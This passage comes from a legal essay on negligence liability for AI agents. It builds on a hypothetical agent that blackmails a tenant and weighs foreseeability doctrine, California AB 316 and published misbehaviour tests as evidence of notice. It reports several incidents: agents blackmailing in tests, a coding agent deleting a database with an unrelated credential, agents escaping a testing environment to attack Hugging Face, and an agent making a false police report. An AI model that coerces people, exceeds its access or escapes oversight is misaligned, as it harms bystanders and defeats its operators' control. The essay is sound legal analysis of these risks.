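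Shambaugh's case would be harder. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), a Chicago community group handed out leaflets in a real estate agent's home suburb to shame him into changing how he did business. The Supreme Court held that the leaflets did not lose First Amendment protection merely because the group meant them to be coercive. An AI agent's post about how a public software project treats contributors is closer to those leaflets than to blackmail. Shambaugh could still sue over false statements of fact, but probably not over the pressure.

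Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services and their users from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would protect a website that merely hosted the agent's attack, but probably not a company whose model composed the threat, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text falls outside the protection. The Court decided the case without ruling on that point.

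The software firm might argue that the diagnosis came from the tenant's own email, but her complaint is about the threat, which she did not write. The manager could argue that he or she was only a user of the service and that another company's model supplied the words. But the manager supplied the goal and the files, and so helped to create the message. Courts have not yet settled how the statute applies when an agent writes to a stranger on a customer's behalf.

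## Whether the exact act or only its kind must be foreseeable

Unless a legislature imposes liability without fault, the tenant has to show that the defendants should have foreseen her harm. Although nobody foresaw the exact email she received, many people have foreseen that an AI agent might threaten someone, so her case may depend on how specifically the court describes what happened.

### Three descriptions of one threat

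The tenant's lawyer might say that the agent made a mistake, and anyone who sells or uses AI agents knows that they make mistakes. The defendants would say that this agent used this diagnosis against this tenant, which nobody could have predicted, since the laboratory and the software firm had never heard of her. A description between these two is that an agent pursuing a goal may threaten a person who stands in its way.

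Invented figures show how much the odds depend on how the act is described. Suppose, as before, that the firm's agent sends 100,000 messages a year and that one in 10,000 contains a threat. Suppose also that the messages go to 5,000 tenants, that one message in 100 contains some error, and that one threat in ten uses health information.

| Description of the harm | How likely it is in a year | Who probably wins on foreseeability |
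|---|---|---|
| An agent may err | About 1,000 errors | The tenant |
| An agent pressing toward a goal may threaten someone | About 10 threats, and almost certainly at least one | Depends on the evidence |
| This agent will use this diagnosis against this tenant | About 1 chance in 5,000 | The defendants |

The middle description best fits the firm's decision about whether to buy a filter for outgoing messages. A filter protects all 5,000 tenants, so the firm considers the risk to all of them. The firm does not need to know which tenant the agent will threaten, or over what.

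The defendants' best reason for wanting the foreseeable harm described in more detail is the danger of hindsight. Once an agent has threatened someone, jurors may find it hard to believe that a careful company could have missed the risk. With a more detailed description, the tenant must connect her evidence to what the defendants could have known beforehand. But a court that required every detail to be foreseeable would hardly ever hold anyone liable, because no two accidents are exactly alike.

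### What existing law requires

The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for this injury, because the risk that made his act careless was that the gun might go off.

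This standard counts against both extreme descriptions. If the software firm's only careless act was failing to check the agent's arithmetic, the risk was a wrong bill, and the tenant could not hold the firm liable for blackmail by calling both the bill and the blackmail errors. If the firm carelessly left out a filter for threats, however, the risk included threats of many sorts, and the firm could not escape liability by pointing out that this one involved a diagnosis. The Restatement still leaves room for argument because, as Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable*, it leaves the level of generality to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

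*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) concerns whether the victim was foreseeable. A railroad guard helped a passenger onto a moving train and knocked loose his package, which held fireworks. They exploded, and scales farther along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled against her. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the railroad owed her no duty because nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone standing so far away.

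Unlike Palsgraf, the tenant was a foreseeable plaintiff to the manager, who put her on the agent's list. The programmer whom an agent pressured during the British government's hacking test was closer to Palsgraf's position, having no connection with the test. Even so, someone who gives a hacking agent internet access can expect that it might reach outsiders.

Liability in English law also depends on whether the kind of damage was foreseeable. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, the court in London that heard the appeal, held that the defendants were not liable for the fire, although they could have foreseen that the oil would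 foul the wharf.

The tenant's opponents would compare the fouling to a stream of annoying reminders, and the fire to blackmail. But the wharf owner lost because of the evidence about what the defendants knew. Other plaintiffs later sued over the same fire and won in 1966, when the Privy Council decided on different evidence that the ship's engineer should have recognized a small risk of fire.

In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that a foreseeable kind of injury was enough for liability, even though the injury happened in an unforeseeable way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in with a friend, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporized and exploded, and the boy was badly burned. The workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a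 lamp, though not that there would be an explosion.

The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v. Turner* (1964). A worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man nearby. His employer could have foreseen a splash, but nobody knew that the heat would make the cover react. The judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the man lost his claim. Both victims suffered burns, so the results differed because of how the judges described the cause.

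The tenant's case is closer to *Hughes* than to *Doughty*. If the software firm should have foreseen that its agent might threaten people, it matters little that the agent found the material for its threat in an old email. Nobody knew about the chemical reaction in *Doughty*, whereas blackmailers have long used private information.

American courts can also treat an injury as foreseeable when it happened in an unusual way. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, quotes a Connecticut decision in which the test was whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". In an older case Abungu cites, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable. But Abungu finds that most courts pay close attention to the particular injury and plaintiff, and that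 a claim can fail if the chain of events was too unexpected.

### Abungu's proposals

Abungu asks at which stage of a negligence case the law should change. Abungu considers only personal injury, defined to include harm to mental well-being, and the main examples involve physical injury. In one, a hospital's agent wrongly assigns a low priority to a heart patient's surgery and the patient dies. The proposals would apply to the tenant's claim against the laboratory if the threat made her ill, but not if she only lost her wages. They also would not cover claims against the software firm or the manager.

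Abungu would leave breach unchanged, because courts already judge carelessness by the range of dangers that the conduct created. In an example Abungu borrows from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless. Similarly, if two landlords set up the same agent in the same way and only one agent makes a threat, both landlords took the same risk. Abungu would also leave scope of liability unchanged, because juries can weigh the facts of each case and both sides have a fair chance.

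Abungu sees the main obstacle in duty, where a judge can end the case before trial. States differ widely here:

| How a state decides duty | Examples | What Abungu would change |
|---|---|---|
| Courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable | Oregon | Nothing |
| Courts presume a duty unless strong policy reasons count against it | Iowa, Nebraska | Accept such reasons only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security |
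| Courts examine the particular facts | New York | Replace this inquiry with a broad category of foreseeable harm |

The proposed category would include any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. In New York today, the laboratory might persuade a judge that nobody could have predicted that its model would connect an old email with an employer's name. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the tenant's injury fell within the category. The laboratory could still argue to the jury that the act was unpredictable when disputing breach or scope.

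Abungu justifies this change by arguing that developers choose to build unpredictable systems. They could use simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but prefer neural networks because those perform better. They also choose to let agents work out their own steps. Abungu concludes that developers who make these choices for commercial reasons should not escape liability just because the results are hard to predict.

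The argument is overstated as a claim about technology. A decision tree cannot do most of what people want from a language model, so a laboratory could not build the same product in a more transparent form. The argument is more convincing when applied to a particular use. The software firm could have sold landlords a program that sent fixed reminder letters, which could not have improvised a threat to a tenant. The firm chose an agent that writes its own messages, but Abungu's proposal would not apply to it.

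Abungu also considers an objection from Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make people more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that developers can take general precautions without predicting each failure. The second reply fits the tenant's case well, because a person who reads every message before it goes out can stop a threat that no one predicted.

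But the tenant's hardest dispute may come after duty is established. A jury told to consider how the harm happened could still decide that a threat over a diagnosis was too unexpected to fall within the scope of liability. Gabriel Weil, who advocates strict liability, would therefore have courts define foreseeability broadly when they decide scope. Abungu agrees with Weil's general approach and accepts that the argument about developers' choices could also apply to scope, but would change only the law of duty.

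### Alignment failures as a class

Lior also concentrates on scope, and divides the risks of AI into misuse by people, malfunctions and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals that differ from those people gave it. The first two raise few problems of foreseeability. Alignment failures are harder because experts constantly warn about them but can rarely predict which one will happen next.

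Lior argues that courts should describe these failures broadly. AI companies sell their technology knowing that the alignment problem is inherent in it. If a victim had to show that the company could have foreseen the specific failure, companies and users could cite the alignment problem as a reason nobody was liable. Lior concludes that a jury need only find that the harm came from a general type of risk that a reasonable person would have tried to reduce.

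This puts the tenant in a strong position, perhaps too strong. Alignment failures range from a rude email to an AI system destroying the world to make paperclips, a thought experiment Lior mentions. If knowing about that whole class were enough to make a harm foreseeable, foreseeability would hardly limit liability for careless companies. The rent-collection agent's threat also may not belong to the class, since the agent was pursuing the goal the manager gave it. The threat counts as an alignment failure only if that goal included an unstated condition that the agent behave decently.

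Lior's paper also suggests something narrower and more useful, that specialists in the field where a company uses AI can identify the harms to expect there. An experienced debt collector could tell a jury that collectors are often tempted to threaten and shame debtors, and that firms have to guard against it. That testimony would support the middle description without relying on a general fear of AI.

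Yao accepts that a general description of the act can help to establish a duty, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties. The laboratory, the software firm and the manager could all have known that agents sometimes threaten people, so this knowledge alone does not show which of them is more at fault.

Yao is right about this, but foreseeability was never meant to decide liability alone. The court also has to ask what each defendant carelessly did, and whether the threat was among the risks of that act. The manager's careless act may have been sharing the mailbox, and the firm's may have been leaving out a filter. A laboratory that had trained its model as well as anyone could, and had warned the firm clearly, might not have been careless even if it knew some risk remained.

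In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane distinguishes the parties by what they could have found out. People are bad at predicting AI systems because they expect them to behave like humans. Developers could learn much more by testing, but have little incentive to look for behavior that might make them liable. Rane therefore argues that responsibility should depend on how carefully each party acted on what it knew about the system's tendencies. A court would ask whether the developer knew or should have known of the danger, whether it used the best available tests, and whether it deliberately avoided finding out.

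Under Rane's framework, courts would also ask whether unpredictable behavior could cause serious harm where people use the system, and whether a human can override an unreasonable decision. Both answers favor the tenant. Rent collection affects people's homes, and the agent had access to private health information. The manager could have switched the agent off, but the agent sent the threat without review, so nobody had a chance to stop it.

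These questions are easier to answer than whether anyone could have foreseen the exact message, and they make it harder for a laboratory to benefit from ignorance. But the court must still choose how broadly to describe the danger. If a laboratory tested carefully for threats to business executives but never considered threats to tenants, the court would have to decide whether the first danger should have alerted the laboratory to the second.

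### Whether the agent's decision breaks the chain

The defendants might argue that even if they were careless, the agent's own decision was a superseding cause, meaning an intervening act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Abungu cites Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, who argue that an AI system's unforeseeable acts often break the causal link between a human error and the victim's injury.

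Courts have long dealt with similar arguments about people. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), gasoline leaked from a railroad tank car and exploded when a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if he had lit the match carelessly, but not if he had lit it maliciously, because the railroad had no reason to expect arson.

A defendant can be liable for another person's deliberate wrong, however, when the risk of that wrong is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a railroad carried a young woman past her station and left her to walk back through a dangerous area, where two men raped her. Virginia's highest court held that their crimes did not excuse the railroad, because it should have foreseen such an attack. The American Law Institute's Second Restatement applies the same principle whether the other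 person's act is innocent, careless or criminal. Under the Third Restatement, liability again depends on whether the harm resulted from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful.

On that reasoning, the agent's decision to make a threat would not protect a firm that should have installed a filter against threats, because the filter was needed in case the agent made that decision. This would be true even if the agent were a person. The decision might protect a defendant whose carelessness had nothing to do with threats, such as a manager who only forgot to set a spending limit.

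The defendants also have to explain how software they built, sold or ran can count as an outside actor. When a van's brakes fail, the brakes don't count as an intervening actor between the mechanic and the accident. Likewise, if the agent is a tool, its threat is just the way the tool behaved. A defendant that argues the agent was independent enough to break the chain of causation risks strengthening the case for vicarious liability, because that independence makes the agent look more like an employee.

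People's decisions after the threat are more likely to count as a superseding cause. If the manager read the message and chose to use it, the laboratory could argue that responsibility had shifted to the manager. The tenant's employer might have broken the law by dismissing her because of an illness, and the defendants could blame the employer for her lost wages. That argument should fail if threats of exposure were foreseeable, because such a threat works only if the employer might react badly.

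### California's Assembly Bill 316

California has barred one version of the argument that the agent acted on its own. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, and added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to the laboratory, the software firm and the manager.

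The section expressly preserves other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or someone else's fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified its effect on defenses and evidence. The table shows how the section applies to arguments the defendants might make.

| Argument | Probable treatment under the section |
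|---|---|
| The agent chose to threaten her by itself, so we are not liable | Barred |
| No careful company would have expected an agent like this to make threats | Allowed |
| Another company caused the problem by giving the agent too much access | Allowed |
| The agent's choice was an unforeseeable superseding cause | Unclear |

The last argument is difficult because it combines the forbidden defense with evidence that the section allows. The prohibition would mean little if a defendant could avoid it by using the term "superseding cause". But a judge cannot ignore the section's protection for evidence about causation and foreseeability. The judge could resolve this by letting the defendants present evidence that the threat was unforeseeable, while telling jurors that the agent's autonomy does not in itself excuse anyone.

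Baker Botts fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The tenant still depends on ordinary negligence law, because the section does not give her a new claim, make her harm foreseeable or require the defendants to disprove fault. Yao adds that the statute leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

### The FTC chairman's refusal to blame the agent

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has rejected the idea that agents are independent actors. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, people would not ask what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes his promise to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing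 of these tools" while in office.

Ferguson's example covers the easy case, in which someone told the tool to do the harmful thing. But the manager told the agent to collect rent, and nobody told it to threaten anyone. Brinsa reports that Ferguson also claims that when companies said an AI system had escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what people had told it to do. Whether that is true depends again on how specifically the system's conduct is described. If the agent in the British hacking test was told to solve the exercise, it was following its instructions, but nobody had told it to invent identities and mislead a programmer.

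An incident that Brinsa describes suggests that the access available to an agent better connects its conduct with the people behind it. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, had a problem with its login credentials. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database. The agent broke its written safety rules, but it used only access that was available to it. Similarly, the manager's decision to connect the whole mailbox made a threat over a diagnosis possible, whatever the agent's instructions said.

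Ferguson's remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out, and they concern statutes that the FTC enforces. The tenant herself cannot sue under the FTC Act. Other federal laws may also be hard to apply to agents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents. Zweifel-Keegan cites the main federal hacking statute, which requires intentional access. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped for agents' actions.

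Ferguson has not said that developers should be liable for everything their models do, either. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he opposed the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson's view is that a company that sells a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. The tenant's landlord did not plan to break any law, so a similar test in her case would have to depend on what the laboratory knew about its own model.

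## Whether published misbehavior tests change what counts as foreseeable

If the tenant's case depends on what the laboratory knew about its model, published tests are her most obvious evidence. Since May 2025, laboratories and government researchers have reported models that blackmail, deceive or pressure people in misbehavior tests. Her lawyer could argue that these reports changed what a defendant knew or should have known, even though the legal standard has not changed. That argument is much easier to defend than the claim that the reports created a stricter legal standard for developers. It also makes the date of each report and its likely readers important.

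### An old standard and new information

*Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954) shows how new knowledge can change the result of a case without changing the law. In 1947, two men entered an English hospital for minor operations and were left paralyzed. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of anesthetic in disinfectant, and the court found that the disinfectant had seeped in through invisible cracks. A textbook first drew attention to this danger in 1951. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that did the same thing in 1954 would have been negligent under the same rule.

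Published tests could affect the software firm in the same way. In the earlier example, a filter on the rent-collection agent's messages costs $50,000 a year and saves $160,000 a year if the agent tends to make threats. A careful firm buys it if

B < q × S

where B is the cost of the filter, S is the yearly saving if the agent has the tendency, and q is the chance, on the evidence available, that it does. Suppose that a careful firm in 2024 would have put q at 5%. The expected saving was then $8,000, and doing without the filter was reasonable. If the published tests raise q to 50%, the expected saving is $80,000, and doing without it is careless. The formula is the same in both years.

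Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, apply this reasoning to businesses that deploy agents. They argue that a deployer "knows or ought to know" of the risk of such harm because of published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. They extend this argument to company directors whose staff use agents without permission, because the practice is now so common that directors should look for it.

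Blycha and colleagues rely partly on Australian law, under which a risk is foreseeable unless it is far-fetched or fanciful. That test is easy to meet, and meeting it does not show that any particular precaution was worth its cost. They also propose a system for registering and controlling agents, which looks more necessary if every responsible director must have one. But they are right on their main point, that a business deploying agents cannot excuse itself by saying it never thought of a well-publicized danger.

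Testing can affect the standard indirectly, by becoming an industry custom. Even then, a jury would apply the usual standard to new evidence of what reasonable care requires. Only a court or legislature could make testing a fixed legal requirement.

### The duty to know and to test

Courts expect more knowledge from a manufacturer than from an ordinary person. Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas for 33 years and developed two diseases from asbestos, one of which killed him. The manufacturers said that nobody had recognized the danger to insulation workers until studies in the 1960s. But medical journals had discussed asbestos disease since the 1930s, and none of the manufacturers had tested what their products did to the people who installed them. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against them. Judge John Minor Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer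 must have the knowledge and skill of an expert, keep up with scientific discoveries, and test its own product. The research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved".

Under *Borel*, a laboratory could not defend itself by saying that its staff had never read another laboratory's report on blackmail. It would also have to test its own model rather than assume that the model was different. The duty to test matters more to the tenant than the duty to read other laboratories' reports, because no published test covers every model or use.

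*Borel* has limits. The court applied Texas law to a failure to warn about a fatal disease, and a threat to one tenant calls for much less research than asbestos did. The expert standard also applies only to a product's makers, which include the software firm that built the agent but not the manager who subscribed to it.

### What a system card proves against each defendant

A system card is most damaging as evidence against the laboratory that wrote it. The hearsay rule usually excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true, but it does not exclude a defendant's own statements when they are offered against it. If the laboratory's card reports that the model blackmailed people in tests, the tenant can use it to prove both that the model did so and that the laboratory knew.

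Against anyone else, she would mainly use the card to show notice. The hearsay rule allows this because notice depends on whether a reader would have learned of the danger, not on whether every figure was right. To prove that the figures were right, she would probably need an expert who could explain the tests and rely on them.

| Defendant | What the card helps to prove | What the tenant still needs |
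|---|---|---|
| The laboratory that wrote it | Actual knowledge of how that model behaved | Evidence that it left out a reasonable precaution |
| A rival laboratory | That an expert would have known such models might make threats | Evidence that its own model shared the tendency |
| The software firm | That it should have known about the model it was buying | Evidence that a careful maker of collection software would read the card |
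| The property manager | Very little | A warning, complaint or news report that reached the office |
| A hobbyist | Depends on what the hobbyist had read | Evidence of what the hobbyist knew |

Anthropic's June 2025 experiments are better evidence of foreseeability against rivals than its May 2025 system card, because they included rivals' models. Google could have argued that a card about Claude Opus 4 was not evidence about its own models, but that argument would be hard to make after the June results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A card on one model is also weaker notice about its successors, because the laboratory may have trained them differently.

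The manager probably never saw a system card, and a court would not expect a property office to read one. A hobbyist who installs agent software at home may know far more. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement takes into account knowledge that most people lack, so a hobbyist who follows AI research cannot claim to know as little as an ordinary landlord. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer kept it on a machine isolated from personal data. That precaution suggests the operator had thought about what the agent might do to its owner, though perhaps not about what it might do to strangers.

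### Whether a jury would hear about staged tests

A judge must decide whether a test resembles the tenant's case closely enough to be useful, and that depends on what the tenant wants to prove with it. In *Exum v. General Electric* (1987), in which hot grease burned a fast-food worker, a federal appeals court explained that earlier accidents must closely resemble the plaintiff's if she offers them to prove that a product is dangerous. To prove notice, she need only show that they should have warned the defendant.

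The blackmail experiments should pass the easier test, because the model's method closely resembled the rent-collection agent's. They would have trouble with the harder one, because the model had a different motive and fewer alternatives. A judge could admit them and tell jurors to consider them only as evidence of notice, or exclude them if a figure such as 96% seemed likely to mislead jurors more than it helped them.

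Expert testimony must pass a separate reliability test. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the tenant must show that her expert probably used sound methods and applied them soundly to the facts. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is the precedent most likely to hurt her. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals he had worked with, and his experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumors after massive doses. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude this testimony because the gap between the data and the experts' opinion was too great.

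The blackmail experiments are like those massive doses, since their purpose was to see whether a model would ever choose blackmail. A court should exclude an expert who multiplied the 96% by the number of overdue tenants, but an expert who ran the same rent-collection agent thousands of times on realistic files would have much better evidence. The tenant's lawyer should therefore ask the laboratory early to preserve the exact version of the model, because laboratories retire old models and the expert will need that version for testing.

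### The objection that the tests are contrived

Defendants will also tell the jury that the scenarios were contrived. They are right that the tests provide little evidence of how often an agent will threaten someone, because nobody has shown that the blackmail scenarios match real office work. Crash tests, a common comparison, are contrived too, but engineers choose their speeds and angles to match real collisions.

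A careful company would not ignore the tests even if it discounted their results heavily. Suppose the software firm puts the chance that its agent tends to make threats at only 20%. The filter's expected saving is then $32,000, less than its $50,000 cost. But the firm could first run 30,000 simulated collection messages at 50 cents each, for $15,000. If the simulation finds the tendency, the firm buys the filter and is $110,000 better off, before subtracting the cost of the simulation. The simulation is therefore worth $22,000 at a 20% chance, more than it costs, but was worth only $5,500 at the 5% chance that seemed reasonable in 2024.

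On these invented figures, the published tests trigger the duty to test from *Borel*, so the firm must find out whether it needs a filter, but they do not require it to buy one. A firm that dismissed the published scenarios as unrealistic and never ran a realistic one would have a poor defense.

The objection is also weaker now that agents have pressured real people, in the attack on the matplotlib maintainer and in the British government's hacking test, though without threatening to reveal a secret. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards.

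### Later fixes and perfect scores

Suppose the laboratory retrains its model after the threat, and the new version stops making threats. The tenant may want to tell the jury about the retraining, but Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars her from using a later fix to prove negligence or a defect, partly because companies might otherwise be slower to make repairs. She can still use it to prove that a fix was feasible if the laboratory disputes that. The laboratory can keep the retraining out by conceding feasibility, but then she no longer has to prove that part of her case.

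California's rule is more generous to plaintiffs in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a vehicle plunged into a canyon, and the plaintiff blamed its aluminum gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to iron, and California's highest court let the jury hear about the change. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence out of one.

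| When the fix was made and what the tenant would use it to prove | Federal court | California state court |
|---|---|---|
| Before the threat, for any purpose | Allowed | Allowed |
| After the threat, to prove negligence | Excluded | Excluded |
| After the threat, to prove a design defect in a strict liability claim | Excluded | Allowed |
| After the threat, to prove a disputed fix was feasible | Allowed | Allowed |
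| By a different laboratory, at any time | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |

The table covers only the rules on later fixes, and a judge might exclude the evidence for another reason. The last row helps the tenant most if she is suing a rival of Anthropic, because the rules protect only a defendant's own repairs and Anthropic has published the methods it used. Some federal courts have held that tests and investigations after an accident are not fixes, so she may be able to use the laboratory's study of what went wrong.

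Recent Claude models never resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test for it. Anthropic could cite this result as evidence of care if one of its own models made a threat. A tenant suing a rival laboratory over its model's threat could cite the same result as evidence that a fix was feasible.

Many laboratories keep selling an older model after releasing a safer one because customers have built products around the older one. If the older model threatens the tenant, the tenant can use the safer one to show that the laboratory had a fix and left the old version on sale. Rule 407 does not exclude that evidence, because the fix came before the threat. The laboratory would have to explain why it neither withdrew the older model nor warned the firms still using it.

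A perfect score can also mislead. For decades, asbestos companies cited a 1946 study of American shipyards that concluded that covering pipes with asbestos was relatively safe. But most of the workers studied had done the job for less than ten years, too short a time for the disease to show. A blackmail score of zero can similarly miss misbehavior, as Claude Mythos 5's treatment of a maintainer showed, and a laboratory that relied on that score alone would not have kept up with the science.

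### Punitive damages for conscious disregard

Tests can also increase the damages a laboratory pays. California allows punitive damages if a plaintiff proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant acted despicably and consciously disregarded other people's safety or rights. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also prove that an officer, director or senior manager was involved in the wrongdoing or approved it.

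The best-known example also depended on a company's own tests. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a Ford Pinto burst into flames after another car hit it from behind, badly burning a 13-year-old boy. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and it could have made each car safer for a few dollars. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld.

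The tenant would need similar facts, such as a test that found threats, a cheap remedy and a decision by senior staff to release the model without it. A system card helps show the last of these, since senior staff normally approve a release and would be expected to know what the card reports. But knowing that a product will hurt someone is not enough, since every carmaker knows that some of its customers will die on the road. In *Borel*, the jury found most of the manufacturers negligent but none of them grossly negligent. A laboratory that published its bad results and spent heavily on fixing the problems would look conscientious, even if some remained.

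Punitive damages also require an underlying tort. If the tenant suffered only distress that negligence law does not recognize, she cannot recover punitive damages in negligence either. If she has a valid claim worth $50,000, the Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) suggests an upper limit of about nine times that sum in most cases, or $450,000. English courts rarely award punitive damages, following *Rookes v. Barnard* (1964), which mostly reserves them for abuses by officials and for defendants who calculated that they would profit from the wrong.

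### How three current suits argue that harm was foreseeable

Three California suits from autumn 2026 make allegations about what AI companies knew. All three rely on an attack in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The allegations mostly concern hacking by agents under test rather than coercion by a product someone had bought.

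Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the complaint's timeline, which draws on reports by OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator. The agents allegedly reached the internet by May 26 and took control of an internal software tool on June 26. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and restarted the evaluations on July 7, and the agents attacked Hugging Face within days.

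This sequence is much better evidence of notice than a general report about AI, because it involves the same agents and testing environment shortly before the harm. It is as if the manager switched off the rent-collection agent after a threat on Monday and restarted it unchanged on Wednesday. The important question is what OpenAI understood on July 5. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew the agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

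California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state says OpenAI is "well aware" that its models often take destructive, deceptive and adversarial actions to complete their tasks. That description is broad enough to include coercion, so it would help the tenant's case if a court accepted it.

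The state relies on nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The introduction to the complaint does not cite a system card. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to carry out the continuous monitoring it promised in its safety framework.

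The figure of 80 is evidence of notice only to the extent that OpenAI knew about the incidents before July. Later discoveries could not have warned it of the July attack, and the complaint describes some incidents that came to light afterward. The count also doesn't give a rate without the number of tests. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the early signs, but the two would lead to very different results in a damages case, because missing a sign is carelessness, while ignoring one may be conscious disregard.

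OpenAI could cite other laboratories' practices in its defense. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to keep models under control during tests. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following common industry practice would not be a complete defense.

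Also in November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, seeking an injunction. LASST's founder and the law firm that brought the September suit are among the lawyers, so the two suits are not independent. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits try to prove knowledge largely from executives' statements. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also list recent incidents, including an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police about a murder.

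The executives' statements would do little to help the tenant show that the harm was foreseeable, because fear of human extinction is far too general to warn anyone that an agent sending rent reminders might coerce a tenant. The false police report is more useful to her because it shows an agent doing something that could hurt particular people, though one incident cannot show how common such conduct is.

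As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on foreseeability in any of these suits, and perhaps none will. The plaintiffs rely mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which does not require them to prove negligence. They want injunctions or civil penalties, not compensation for a victim. LASST claims as its injury the staff time it spent briefing people about the attack.

Suits by chatbot users come closer to the tenant's position because the plaintiffs want damages. Plaintiffs in seven suits filed in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man suing OpenAI, calls the harm a "predictable result" of design choices and not "an unforeseen edge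 case". If the tenant's case reached document discovery, such internal warnings could help her more than any published test.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

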